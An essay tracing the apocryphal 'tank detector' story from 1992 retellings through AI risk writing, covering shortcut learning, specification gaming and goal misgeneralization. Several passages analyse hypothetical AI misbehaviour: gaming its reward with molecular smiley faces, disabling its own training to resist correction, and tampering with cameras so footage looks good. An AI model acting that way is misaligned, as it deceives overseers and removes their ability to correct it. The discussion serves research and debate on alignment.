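# The Neural Network Tank Story in AI Risk Writing, and the Documented Examples That Replaced It

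## The tank story and the terms needed to judge it

The neural network tank story is a cautionary anecdote about machine learning. The US Army trains a neural network (a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections between many simple units) to find camouflaged tanks in photographs, but the network learns to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead. Teachers, journalists and textbook writers have repeated the story since at least 1992, mostly as a warning about carelessly collected data. In the 2000s, writers on existential risk (threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) also began using it to support a more ambitious claim, that an AI system can pass every test its makers set and still have learned a concept they did not intend.

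Nobody has found a first-hand source for the story, and it probably never happened as told. But researchers have since documented real cases of the kind of failure it describes, some found by accident and others created on purpose. How well those cases can replace the story depends on what exactly went wrong in it, which is less obvious than the punchline suggests.

### The standard version

The version of the story that AI risk writers know best comes from a chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In it, researchers take 200 photographs, 100 of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They train the network on 50 of each until it outputs "yes" for every tank photograph and "no" for every photograph of empty forest. Then they test it on the 100 photographs they held back, and it gets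 all of them right. They give the network to the Pentagon, which soon returns it, complaining that in its own tests the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

According to a footnote in the chapter, the story may be apocryphal. In *Magical Categories*, an essay from the same year, Yudkowsky repeats that he never tracked down an original source. The decade, the weather and the nationality of the tanks vary between tellings.

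The network in the story learns by supervised learning. People label a set of examples with the right answers, and a training procedure fits the program to those labels so that it can label new examples. Success on the training examples proves little because, as Yudkowsky points out, the network could have stored a hundred special cases (photo 1 yes, photo 2 no, and so on) that would be useless on photo 101. In Fraser's earlier telling (1998), the researchers worry about this themselves and lock half the photographs in a vault before training starts.

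The photographs in the vault make up a held-out test, a check on examples that played no part in training. This is a good way to detect whether a network has merely memorized its training photographs, which was the worry that prompted the test. Such a network would have to guess on the other hundred, and the chance of guessing 100 yes-or-no answers correctly is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. So the researchers in the story had excellent evidence that their network had learned something general, but they were wrong about what it had learned.

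Held-out photographs usually come from the same source as the training photographs, and in the story they came from the same outings. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each example is drawn separately from one unchanging source. A good score on i.i.d. held-out data supports a prediction about more data from that source, but it doesn't guarantee a good score if the source changes. The Pentagon's photographs came from a different source, presumably with tanks and clouds in other combinations. A distribution shift is a difference like this one between the conditions in which people collect training data and the conditions in which they use the system.

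In the tank story, the network used cloudiness as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut feature as one that helps a program do well on i.i.d. tests but makes it do poorly on data from elsewhere. The paper lists "the tank legend" among the many names under which researchers had already studied the problem. Another is the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to its questioner's posture. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) observes that the field still has no agreed formal definition. An informal definition is enough for the tank story because clouds are easy to distinguish from tanks.

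### Four kinds of photograph, sixteen rules

If we consider only whether a photograph shows a tank and whether the sky is cloudy, there are four kinds of photograph. A rule for sorting them assigns yes or no to each kind, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible rules.

The training data in the story contain only two of the four kinds of photograph: cloudy ones with a tank, labeled "yes", and sunny ones without a tank, labeled "no". The labels don't determine the answer for a tank in sunshine or for an empty forest under cloud, so 2 × 2 = 4 rules fit the data. One outputs "yes" when there is a tank, one when it is cloudy, one when both hold, and one when either does.

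| Photograph | Correct answer | "Tank" rule | "Cloudy" rule | "Both" rule | "Either" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, cloudy (in training) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| No tank, sunny (in training) | no | no | no | no | no |
| Tank, sunny | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| No tank, cloudy | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| **Score on held-out photographs from the same shoot** | | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
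| **Score when all four kinds are equally common** | | 100% | 50% | 75% | 75% |

Every held-out photograph from the same shoot also shows either a tank under cloud or an empty forest in sunshine. The four rules agree on both, so no number of such photographs can distinguish the rules. Because each rule is certain to produce a perfect score, observing that score does not change their relative odds.

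A new set with equal numbers of all four kinds does distinguish them. The "cloudy" rule gets the sunny tanks and the cloudy forests wrong, so it scores 50%, which is the same as chance and matches what the Pentagon reportedly found. More generally, the rule's score equals ρ, the share of photographs that show either a tank under cloud or an empty forest in sun. ρ was 1 on the researchers' photographs and is 0.5 on the balanced set. If the army had then photographed tanks only in sunshine and empty forest only under cloud, ρ would have been 0 and the network would have been wrong every time.

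In principle, adding two photographs to the training data would fix the problem. A sunny tank would eliminate the "cloudy" and "both" rules, and a cloudy forest would eliminate "cloudy" and "either", leaving only "tank". This fix is less reliable for real networks, because a real photograph has thousands of other features that a network can use to memorize the exceptions.

In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) built a numerical version of nearly the same set-up, which they describe as cows on grass and camels on sand. Background and animal matched in 90% of the training examples and 50% of the test examples, and the researchers made the background easier to learn. When the examples had no individual noise, the model relied on the background first, then switched to the animal to account for the remaining 10%. When each example had its own random noise, the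 model memorized the 10% by their noise, reached zero training error and kept sorting by background. Average accuracy can hide this failure. On Waterbirds, a standard benchmark that shows waterbirds and landbirds against water and land, they report that ordinary training reached 97.3% average test accuracy but 72.6% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

The number of candidate rules also grows very quickly. With n yes/no features there are 2ⁿ kinds of photograph, and 2 to the power 2ⁿ rules for sorting them. Yudkowsky works this out for a black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels, where n is 65,536. No feasible training set narrows that number to a single rule. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that, in general, two settings of a network's parameters can both do well on the training data and still differ on the test data. Which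 one training produces depends partly on luck, such as the random starting values, and partly on inductive bias, the built-in tendencies that make some rules easier to learn than others.

Geirhos and colleagues showed the bias in a small experiment. They trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have solved the task using shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned location. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have taken this particular shortcut.

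So a program may or may not use a shortcut available in its training data. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for checking text classifiers, distinguishes whether an attribute changes the odds of a label in the training data from whether the trained model relies on that attribute. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), researchers planted five misleading correlations in audio data, but the models picked up only four of them as shortcuts. Anyone who noticed the weather in the army's photographs would have had good reason to suspect that the network relied on it, but would still have needed to test the network.

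### Three faults that retellings confuse

Versions of the tank story conflate memorizing the training examples, relying on a shortcut and working towards a wrong objective, which are different faults that need different remedies.

A network that has only memorized its examples, which is called overfitting, fails on any new photograph, including one from the same shoot. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* points out that in some tellings the network fails as soon as the researchers test it on photographs they had kept back. Those tellings describe overfitting, but they blame the weather. If the kept-back photographs came from the same outings, a network that had learned to recognize clouds would have passed.

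A network that relies on a shortcut passes the held-out test and fails after a distribution shift. The network in Yudkowsky's version of the tank story has this fault. Fixing it requires data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the right answer, and a check that the network has stopped using the shortcut.

The objective in the tank story was sound, because every photograph labeled "tank" contained a tank and a network that detected tanks would have scored perfectly. Suppose instead that the army had scored the network on how many of the tanks it reported, with no penalty for false alarms. A network that output "yes" for every photograph would then score perfectly in any weather. Adding more photographs, however varied, would not help, because the fault would be in the scoring. AI researchers call this specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal objective without doing what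 its designer wanted. They call it reward hacking when the score is a training reward or a grader's verdict.

Agents, meaning systems that choose a series of actions, can also go wrong under a correct objective. In goal misgeneralization, an agent trained on a correct reward stays competent in new conditions but pursues a different goal. This resembles the tank story in that the training signal was right and the system still learned the wrong thing. But Shah and colleagues require that the system still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to perform the task well. The tank network probably does not meet this condition, since nothing in the story suggests that it was any good at finding tanks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that the two agent faults can also coincide, because designers may specify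 a goal badly and the system may then generalize badly from it.

These distinctions are easy to overlook. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the story as *Incident 29* and describes it as potentially apocryphal. An automatic classifier has filed the entry under AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values. That category would suit some of the agents researchers have since studied, but not a picture classifier with a correct objective and a badly planned set of photographs.

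The tank story has no provenance, meaning no chain of sources that leads back to someone who watched the network fail. Four kinds of evidence can take its place. Staged demonstrations are failures that researchers build on purpose to study or display, so the cause is known from the start. First-hand reports come from the people who built or tested a system that went wrong, and include enough detail for others to check. Curated lists collect many cases from many sources, and each entry is about as reliable as its provenance. Experiments and measurements on agents cover systems that act rather than label pictures, so they come closest to what the writers on existential risk were worried about.

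## How existential-risk essays used the story, 2006 to 2016

In June 2006 Yudkowsky sent several mailing lists a draft of the chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* and asked readers to point out any gross mistakes. Oxford University Press published it in *Global Catastrophic Risks* two years later. Yudkowsky worked on the risks of advanced AI at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was called the Singularity Institute in 2006. MIRI lists translations of the chapter into five languages, and an abridged version, "Friendly Artificial Intelligence", in the collection *Singularity Hypotheses*.

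The tank story comes in section 6.2, on what Yudkowsky calls technical failure, in which a machine runs code exactly as written but the code does not do what its author thinks it does. His example is a proposal that Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published in 2001. Hibbard wanted intelligent machines to love people, which he thought safer than giving them laws to obey. Engineers would first build simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as innate values, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever the machine was doing and unhappiness would discourage it.

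Yudkowsky follows the quotation with the tank story, then asks whether a network trained to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If it would, and if a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) had that network for its values, the AI might tile the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Nobody would notice anything wrong during development, because a weak AI can only get smiles by doing things that please people. Once it can build things out of atoms at will, making tiny smiley faces is an easier way to get the same reward.

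In the footnote warning that the tank story may be apocryphal, Yudkowsky says he could not find a first-hand report and cites two retellings that give no source. He also says that failures of this type are a major concern for people who build and test real neural networks. This is a separate and more important factual claim, but he gives no example of such a failure in the footnote.

An earlier version of the smiley-face scenario did not use the tank story. *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, May 2003) quotes and answers Yudkowsky's objection that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy an AI built to Hibbard's plan. Yudkowsky already argued in that message that the plan would appear to work until the AI had the power to replace people. So he seems to have reached his conclusion first and used the tank story later to explain it.

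### The argument in five premises

Yudkowsky does not number his premises, but the argument in the chapter and in *Magical Categories* comes to this:

1. Many different concepts fit the same training data.
2. Which of them a program learns depends on its inductive bias.
3. The learned concept and the intended one can agree while conditions stay the same, and come apart when conditions change a great deal.
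4. A sufficiently powerful AI brings about such a change by its own actions.
5. By the time the difference shows, the AI may be able to resist correction.

The tank story illustrates well how several concepts can fit one set of photographs, and how new photographs can distinguish between them. It illustrates the premise about inductive bias less well. As the four-rule example shows, "tank" fitted the photographs as well as "cloudy" did, so something in the network or its training must have led it to learn "cloudy". But nobody in the story trains a different kind of network to find out what.

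The story has no bearing on whether an AI changes its own conditions or resists correction. The network only output "yes" or "no". The Pentagon changed the conditions by bringing its own photographs, and handed the network back when it failed.

Support for the claim that a powerful AI changes its own conditions has to come from optimization theory. In *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), MIRI researcher Nate Soares treats every situation an AI could bring about as a point in a space with three axes: the number of human-shaped objects that seem to show happiness, their average size, and their average moral worth. Almost everything people have seen lies in one small region, where the objects are about two meters tall and matter morally. Maximizing the number doesn't require staying in that region. A given amount of matter makes more small objects than large ones, so the highest counts come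 from tiny objects, and the smallest objects that can mimic happiness have little moral worth. Soares quotes computer scientist Stuart Russell's more general point that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimizer will often push the others to extreme values.

Soares also argues that an AI may resist correction. In his example, an AI gives high ratings to futures full of cheap animatronic people mimicking happiness. It predicts that more training data would lower those ratings, and it is able to disable its own training. If it carries out whichever action it rates highest, it may do so. Both of Soares's arguments are about systems that choose actions to reach a goal, and neither depends on the tank story.

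The smiley-face scenario also combines two faults. If the network counts a molecular smiley face as a smile, it has learned the wrong concept, much as the tank network did. But Yudkowsky argues in *Magical Categories* that even an AI whose concept of a smile matched Hibbard's in every case would, once it was powerful enough, wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. This second fault is specification gaming. The AI has the right concept of a smile, but its designers have chosen the wrong thing to maximize, so better photographs would not prevent it.

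### What the counting argument proves

In *Magical Categories* (August 2008), Yudkowsky counts the possible rules, which he calls concepts, for sorting images of 256 by 256 pixels. The number of possible images, N, is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, which has 19,729 digits. The number of concepts is 2ᴺ.

For any given image, half of the 2ᴺ concepts output "yes" and half output "no", so each label eliminates exactly half of the remaining concepts. After the 100 training photographs in the tank story, 2ᴺ⁻¹⁰⁰ concepts still fit, and after the 100 held-out photographs, 2ᴺ⁻²⁰⁰ do. These concepts are still evenly split between "yes" and "no" on every other image, so a learner with no preference among concepts would have learned nothing about the next photograph. This would remain true until the learner had a label for every possible image, which is why Yudkowsky gives 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ as the minimum number of examples.

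This proves that data alone never determine what a program learns about new cases. The program must have a bias toward some concepts over others before it receives any data, and passing a test doesn't show that this bias matches its makers'.

But the count is no reason to think that the mismatch is likely. It applies equally to every successful image classifier, including programs that read handwritten digits, and to anything else that learns from examples. Nearly all of the 2ᴺ concepts are arbitrary lists of yeses and noes that no practical training method would produce. The share of concepts that are wrong is therefore almost useless for estimating the chance that a trained network has learned a wrong one. For that, we would need experiments showing which concepts real training methods tend to produce. The network that sorted stars from moons by their location is evidence of this kind,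 and the tank story would be too if someone could show that it happened.

Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect trouble with moral categories in particular. He calls "smile", as we would want an AI to use the word, an unnatural category, because its boundary depends on many other things we value. His best example is Terri Schiavo, a brain-damaged woman in Florida whose family fought for years over whether doctors should stop keeping her alive. Suppose we trained an AI on people from ancient Greece, labeled "living" or "dead". The AI could not learn from those labels whether ending Schiavo's life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that matter in such a case never influenced the labels.

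This is more useful than the count because it identifies which new cases will cause problems, namely those that raise a moral question the training data never raised. It works less well for the smiley faces, because hardly anyone would disagree about whether a molecular smiley face is a happy person, whereas people disagreed bitterly about Schiavo.

### The exchange with Hibbard

Hibbard replied to the draft chapter on June 5, 2006, in an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*. He said he had never proposed using networks like the army's, so Yudkowsky was describing the failure of someone else's idea. He also argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, engineers would be able to build recognizers more accurate than people, and molecular smiley faces would certainly not fool those recognizers. Finally, he said he had revised his plan in 2004. In the newer version, one set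 of processes would keep learning to recognize humans and their happiness, reinforced by the agreement of the humans it already recognized. Another set would learn how to behave, reinforced by the happiness that the first set recognized.

Yudkowsky replied the next day that the problem was general to supervised learning, not specific to one bad network, and that Hibbard had not exhibited any algorithm that avoided it. He argued that the army could have used a network the size of a galaxy and got the same result, which looks foolish only to someone who knows what the programmers wanted. He also argued that a superintelligence would not correct the mistake just because it understood what they meant. "The AI *is* the code," he wrote, so programmers do not hand it the code to review and return if it is wrong.

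Neither man asked in these emails whether the army's experiment took place. On June 7 Hibbard referred to "the US Army's primitive neural network experiments" as if they were a matter of record, and argued about what followed from them.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) thought very little followed from the tank story. His own proposal used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to collect as much reward as it can. He asked Yudkowsky to choose whether reinforcement learning failed to produce intelligence or produced an intelligence that was unfriendly to people. He considered the army's network a failure of intelligence that threatened nobody, whereas the smiley-face AI was supposed to be brilliant at everything except recognizing humans. Hibbard called it contradictory to assume that an AI was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley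 face from a human one.

Hibbard also insisted that reinforcement learning is a framework, not a single algorithm. It separates a system's motives from its means of satisfying them, and many algorithms fit it, so the failure of one primitive network could not discredit them all. In a later email he counted natural selection and the scientific method among these algorithms.

Hibbard withdrew the idea of hard-wired recognition and asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger proposal with six conditions. The AI would recognize people and their emotions as accurately as any human, and would keep relearning this as people changed. It would count a dead person as maximally unhappy, so that it had no motive to kill unhappy people. It would combine people's happiness in a way, such as averaging, that gave it no motive simply to change the number of people. It would give unhappiness more weight than happiness.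 It would also model what makes each person happy in the long run and how people affect one another's happiness.

On June 12 Yudkowsky dismissed the conditions as "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic", but he answered the charge of contradiction well. He argued that any program can tell two photographs apart by checking whether their strings of ones and zeros are equal. Classifying them as the user wants is a different task, because nothing in a photograph of a tank marks it as a positive example. In his reversed version of the tank story, the researchers want to detect cloudy days, but a slightly different algorithm learns to detect tanks from the same photographs and labels. They would think that network stupid too. Similarly, a superintelligence could see every difference between a molecular smiley face and a human smile and still count both as positive examples.

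Hibbard replied on June 15 that people constantly rely on agreeing with each other about classifications, and that they agree almost unanimously on what counts as a human. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI rewarded for agreeing with people's classifications will learn to agree with them. Yudkowsky had anticipated this argument, objecting that an AI that seeks human agreement might build tiny molecular speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" He used the same objection in *Magical Categories*, where the AI mass-produces things that, by its own standards, resemble programmers expressing approval.

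Hibbard was right that the tank story, which describes one failed network, cannot show that every reinforcement learner would fail, and Yudkowsky never supplied the general demonstration that Hibbard asked for. Yudkowsky said he was arguing that the proposal would destroy the world, but he established only that intelligence alone would not prevent this.

That was still enough to refute the charge of contradiction. Hibbard assumed that an AI able to tell smiley faces from people would also value them differently, but the ability doesn't imply the preference. A stamp collector, for example, can easily tell stamps from people, but that doesn't determine which the collector will spend money on.

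Hibbard's appeal to human consensus is better, because it identifies a possible source of the missing information. He argues that humans learn by reinforcement and agree about what is human, so an AI that learns by reinforcement will agree too. But humans also have similar brains and upbringings, and this shared inductive bias may explain much of their agreement. An AI rewarded for agreement could also learn either to classify as people do or to get people to signal approval. Both earn the same reward until the AI finds a way to produce the signal without the agreement. Which of the two a particular AI would learn is an empirical question, and in 2006 neither man had any experiments on it.

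Later accounts are unclear about how the exchange ended. Soares writes in a footnote that Hibbard has since acknowledged the flaw in his suggestion. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted a different error, which was that the AI would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. He still held that the claim about tiny smiling faces was wrong, and added that his admission made that claim moot. The error he admitted is in the objective, so an AI could modify humans in this way even if it recognized human happiness perfectly.

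### From a warning to a research problem

By 2015 MIRI's researchers were using the tank story for a different purpose, to explain one way an AI could go wrong when it learns what to value from labeled examples of good and bad outcomes. Soares uses it this way in *The Value Learning Problem*, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced that January as the last of six major reports on the institute's research agenda. If the training data contain real happy people, rated highly, and real suffering people, rated poorly, the simplest rule that fits might be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable. People may never think to include an animatronic doll with a low rating, because the point seems too obvious to them to need an example.

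Soares left open how a program could detect such gaps in its data. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) takes up this problem, which Soares and Fallenstein had named inductive ambiguity identification in 2014. The aim is a classifier that detects when its training data leave an important question open and queries the user. In the tank case, it would detect that one combination of tank and weather was missing and query the user about how to handle it.

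Both papers credit the story to the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who told it in 1992, but the papers' versions differ. In Soares's version, people photograph empty woods on a sunny day and woods with hidden tanks on a cloudy one. The program passes its held-out test and then does poorly on new pictures. In Taylor and colleagues' version, the army wants to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The Soviet tanks are in sunshine and the American ones under cloud, and the researchers become suspicious because the network does so well. At least one version must differ from what the Dreyfus brothers wrote. In *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital, the tanks are again in a forest, but in sunshine.

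Soares calls the story a parable, as do Taylor and colleagues, and Arbital calls it a fable, but none of them repeats Yudkowsky's warning that he could not find a first-hand report. Taylor and colleagues add a footnote about a similar failure, with microscope slides, in the laboratory of the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, who told them about it himself.

Getting a program to choose the right question is hard. One approach is active learning, in which a program keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data so far and has people label new examples that would eliminate some of them. In Taylor and colleagues' example, the program would select a picture of an American tank on a sunny day. Once the user labels it, the program can discard the hypothesis that American tanks are the ones in dim pictures.

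But Arbital describes how the same approach could fail. Brightness is a very simple concept, so the program would probably learn it first. It might then show the user random patterns of pixels at intermediate brightness to find the exact boundary. The user, who doesn't understand what is happening, labels them all "not tanks", and the program ends up with a more precise brightness detector when it needed to ask which concept the user had in mind. Soares expects a similar problem when a program learns values. It might spend a week asking about wind patterns and another about elevation, and ask whether happy-looking people need brains only long after the programmers had lost interest.

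Taylor and colleagues also consider programs that track their own uncertainty. A Bayesian classifier, which assigns probabilities to the possible settings of its parameters, could assign especially high uncertainty to an image of an American tank on a sunny day if one of its parameters represented how much light levels matter. The difficult part is making sure it has the right parameters. Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible labels and guarantees that the set contains the right one, say, 95% of the time. But the guarantee requires new data to resemble the old almost as closely as i.i.d. data would, and Taylor and colleagues want methods that work when a single error could be very harmful.

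They also add a scenario that the usual versions leave out, in which the Soviets learn about the detector and start disguising their tanks as American ones. Using the detector would then change the data it receives. This is as close as the tank story comes to the premise that a powerful AI changes its own conditions, although here people make the change.

Whether the tank story is true matters less for the research topic that Taylor and colleagues describe than for the warning in the 2008 chapter. They use the story to specify a task that a better classifier should be able to do, and an invented example can do this as well as a real one.

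### Models that have learned human categories

In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Hibbard predicted that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn human values. This prediction has held up better than most from that period. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, generally agreed, but answered that "capability does not imply motivation", meaning that an AI might know what people value and still pursue something else.

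Two years later, in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) took Hibbard's side on the smiley faces and suggested a remedy, code that compares the AI's motivations with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had already objected, in a 2011 paper, that if such code aimed to maximize the programmers' satisfaction, the AI might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why an AI that has to check with its programmers before acting would rewire their brains before checking. His objection is fair if every plan must pass the check, but Yudkowsky's worry still applies if the programmers' approval is a score to maximize.

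Loosemore also argued that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would know that its own reasoning was fallible, and would reconsider when its makers protested. A reader's response, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, accepts that the AI would listen and come to believe that its programmers considered its goal a mistake. But it argues that the AI would have no reason to change the goal unless it already wanted to do what they wished. Soares makes the same point by analogy with people, who know that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but use contraceptives anyway.

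In 2012 all of this was speculation about machines that did not exist. Since then, AI companies have trained large language models on enormous amounts of human writing, a stage called pretraining, and these models have learned human categories well. A current chatbot will answer no if asked whether a galaxy full of molecular smiley faces would be a galaxy full of happy people, and it will explain why. The models learned to classify such cases as people do while still far from having the power that made the scenario frightening, since none of them can fill a galaxy with anything.

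In his 2023 essay "Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument", Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, argued that MIRI's writers had expected it to be hard to obtain, in advance, a function that people could consult and that judged outcomes about as well as a human does. He did not claim that they had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. GPT-4, the leading language model at the time, came close to providing such a function, so he thought they should concede that this part of the problem had proved easier than they expected. Yudkowsky and others replied that he had misread the argument. They said that they had always been concerned with what an AI prefers, and that getting human values into its preferences is different from getting them into what it can predict.

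The older texts partly support both sides. In the 2006 emails, Yudkowsky already dismissed the idea that an AI would behave well because it knew what people meant, and Muehlhauser and Soares both separated understanding from motivation years before GPT-4. But *Magical Categories* describes the real problem as communicating the boundaries of categories like "good", which no training data can fully delineate, and this is very close to the problem Barnett had in mind. Muehlhauser named both difficulties in 2012. He thought it was "incredibly hard" to specify "learn human values and maximize that" as a goal, and that building an AI able to pursue such a goal would be harder still. The fairest reading is that MIRI's writers expected two hard problems, and that pretraining has made one of them much easier.

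The premise about inductive bias is the most affected of the five. There are still 2ᴺ ways to classify N images, but large networks trained on enough human writing draw most boundaries roughly where people do, even in strange cases that nobody wrote down for them. The tank network is therefore a poor guide to what a modern language model will misunderstand.

It's less clear what happens when another system searches for outcomes that such a model rates highly. The model's ratings can match people's judgments in every case they think to check and still be high for something bizarre, and the search would favor that outcome. Soares's three axes apply here as well as they did to Hibbard's smile recognizer. People could train the model on each bizarre case as it turned up, but this only helps if they can recognize the case as bad.

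*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that learns to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that searches for actions leading to footage people like. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that the footage shows happy humans whatever is really going on. The model may in some sense "know" about the tampering, but people see only the footage. If they reward the AI for what they see, making people happy and making the footage show happy people earn the same reward. This has the same structure as the tank problem, and it can arise even in a model that has a perfectly good concept of happiness.

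The remaining disagreement is mostly about motives. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training shapes how an AI behaves, and that many different motives could produce the same good behavior. This is the claim that many concepts fit the same data, applied to goals. A chatbot's sensible answers about smiley faces do little to refute this argument, because an AI with quite different motives could give the same answers.

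When a company trains a pretrained model to be helpful, however, the model already has a concept of helping people, so the training can reinforce that concept. The tank network started with no concept of a tank. This probably makes the intended goal a more likely result of training than it seemed in 2006, but how much more likely depends on what trained agents do when their conditions change.

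## The search for a source

After Yudkowsky reported in 2008 that he could not find a first-hand account, other people took up the search. In 2011, readers of LessWrong, an online forum where Yudkowsky had published many of his essays, discussed where the story might have come from. One of them, Thom Blake, had heard it in a computer ethics class and at academic conferences but could not trace it. Another suggested a 1993 report on data collected at Fort Carson, an army base in Colorado, as a possible source. The programmer Jeff Kaufman ruled that report out in *Detecting Tanks* (2015) because the story had already appeared in print in 1992.

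*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, is the largest collection of versions of the story. It quotes more than twenty with their dates, so readers can trace the story back in time. Branwen also spent years looking for a first-hand account and found none.

### Back to 1992

In 1998, Neil Fraser told a version set in the 1980s, in which the photographs are locked in a vault. He thought the story might be apocryphal but added that this "doesn't really matter", because it illustrated how hard it is to understand a trained network. Five years later, Null and Lobur told nearly the same story in a textbook on computer organization. Their version also has 200 photographs, half of them kept secret, and a suspicious Pentagon, but they present it as a real US military research project. The similarities suggest that they took it from Fraser's page, in which case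 they left out his doubt.

In September 1994 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira told a version of the story on RISKS, a mailing list about the dangers of computer systems. In his telling, a defense contractor's network found even well-hidden tanks, then did no better than chance on new images from the client, because the original pictures with tanks had a different average brightness from those without tanks. Pereira asked whether anyone knew if this had happened or was just "urban folklore".

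Earlier that year, the scientists Goodacre, Neal and Kell had cited the story in a review of neural networks for chemical analysis, as a lesson in choosing training data. They credited the BBC television program *Horizon*. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* identifies a similar telling in a different BBC series, *The Machine That Changed the World*, broadcast on November 8, 1991. Branwen thinks the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the source of that version.

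Two people remember hearing the story even earlier. An anonymous reader told Branwen that a lecturer on a master's course had used it in 1990. Chris Brew recalled hearing it in 1984, with pigeons in place of the neural network. Both were writing long afterwards, so the dates could be wrong. If Brew's date is right, a version without a neural network was circulating before neural networks became fashionable again in the late 1980s.

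The oldest printed version that either Kaufman or Branwen found is in "What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do" (1992), by Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart. The story is set in the early days of the perceptron, a simple kind of neural network from the late 1950s. The army photographs some woods without tanks, then the same woods with tanks sticking out from behind the trees. The network learns to tell the two sets apart and also succeeds on pictures kept out of training. To make sure, the researchers take more pictures in the same woods, and the network fails completely on them. Someone finally notices that the original pictures without tanks were taken under cloud and those with tanks in sunshine, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

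The brothers call this "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications", connectionism being the study of neural networks. Hubert Dreyfus repeated the passage almost word for word in his book *What Computers Still Can't Do*, published the same year. *Detecting Tanks* points out that he dropped the words "the legend of", so the book presents the story as fact. Neither version cites a source. The book revises one from 1972, which does not contain the story.

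The Dreyfus brothers wanted to show that neural networks would have trouble matching human intelligence, not to warn about dangerous machines. They started with intelligence-test questions that ask people to continue a sequence. These questions always have more than one possible answer, but most people agree on which answer is simple and reasonable. When a network gives an unexpected answer, we can say that it failed to generalize or, equally well, that it was using a different definition of the category all along. The brothers concluded that a network will share our sense of the right generalization only if it shares the brain's size, architecture, initial connections, configuration and socialization.

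The Dreyfus brothers treated the mismatch as a reason networks would fall short of people. Yudkowsky later started from much the same premise, but he expected the mismatch to persist in a machine far more intelligent than people. The brothers' conclusion has held up poorly, since language models have learned human categories without anything like a human brain, although training on so much human writing may count as a kind of socialization.

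*Detecting Tanks* gives three reasons to suspect somebody made the story up. Even the earliest tellers called it a legend or possibly apocryphal, although Kaufman believed the events could have happened only five or ten years before 1992. The story lets the audience feel superior to experts, who probably weren't so foolish. Many people would have worked on such a project, yet nobody had come forward to say what really happened.

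In October 2017 Kaufman added a correction. A commenter had shown him a 1964 paper on recognizing tanks, so the events could have happened decades earlier than he had thought. This possibility undermines his first reason, since thirty years is plenty of time for a real event to turn into a legend. It also weakens the third, because many people who could have corrected the story in 1992 would have been retired or dead.

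### How the versions disagree

Later tellers changed almost every detail. In 2002, a lecturer at Rice University moved the story to the Gulf War of 1991 and put the network in charge of unmanned tanks. It had trained on flattering photographs of friendly tanks under blue skies and blurry spy photographs of enemy tanks, so the unmanned tanks did nothing on sunny days and fired wildly on hazy ones. In Gordon Rugg's version, from his 2007 statistics textbook, NATO researchers demonstrated their network to a military audience, and its answers seemed random. They had photographed NATO's tanks in sunny Arizona, but their pictures of Warsaw Pact tanks came from the steppes in winter.

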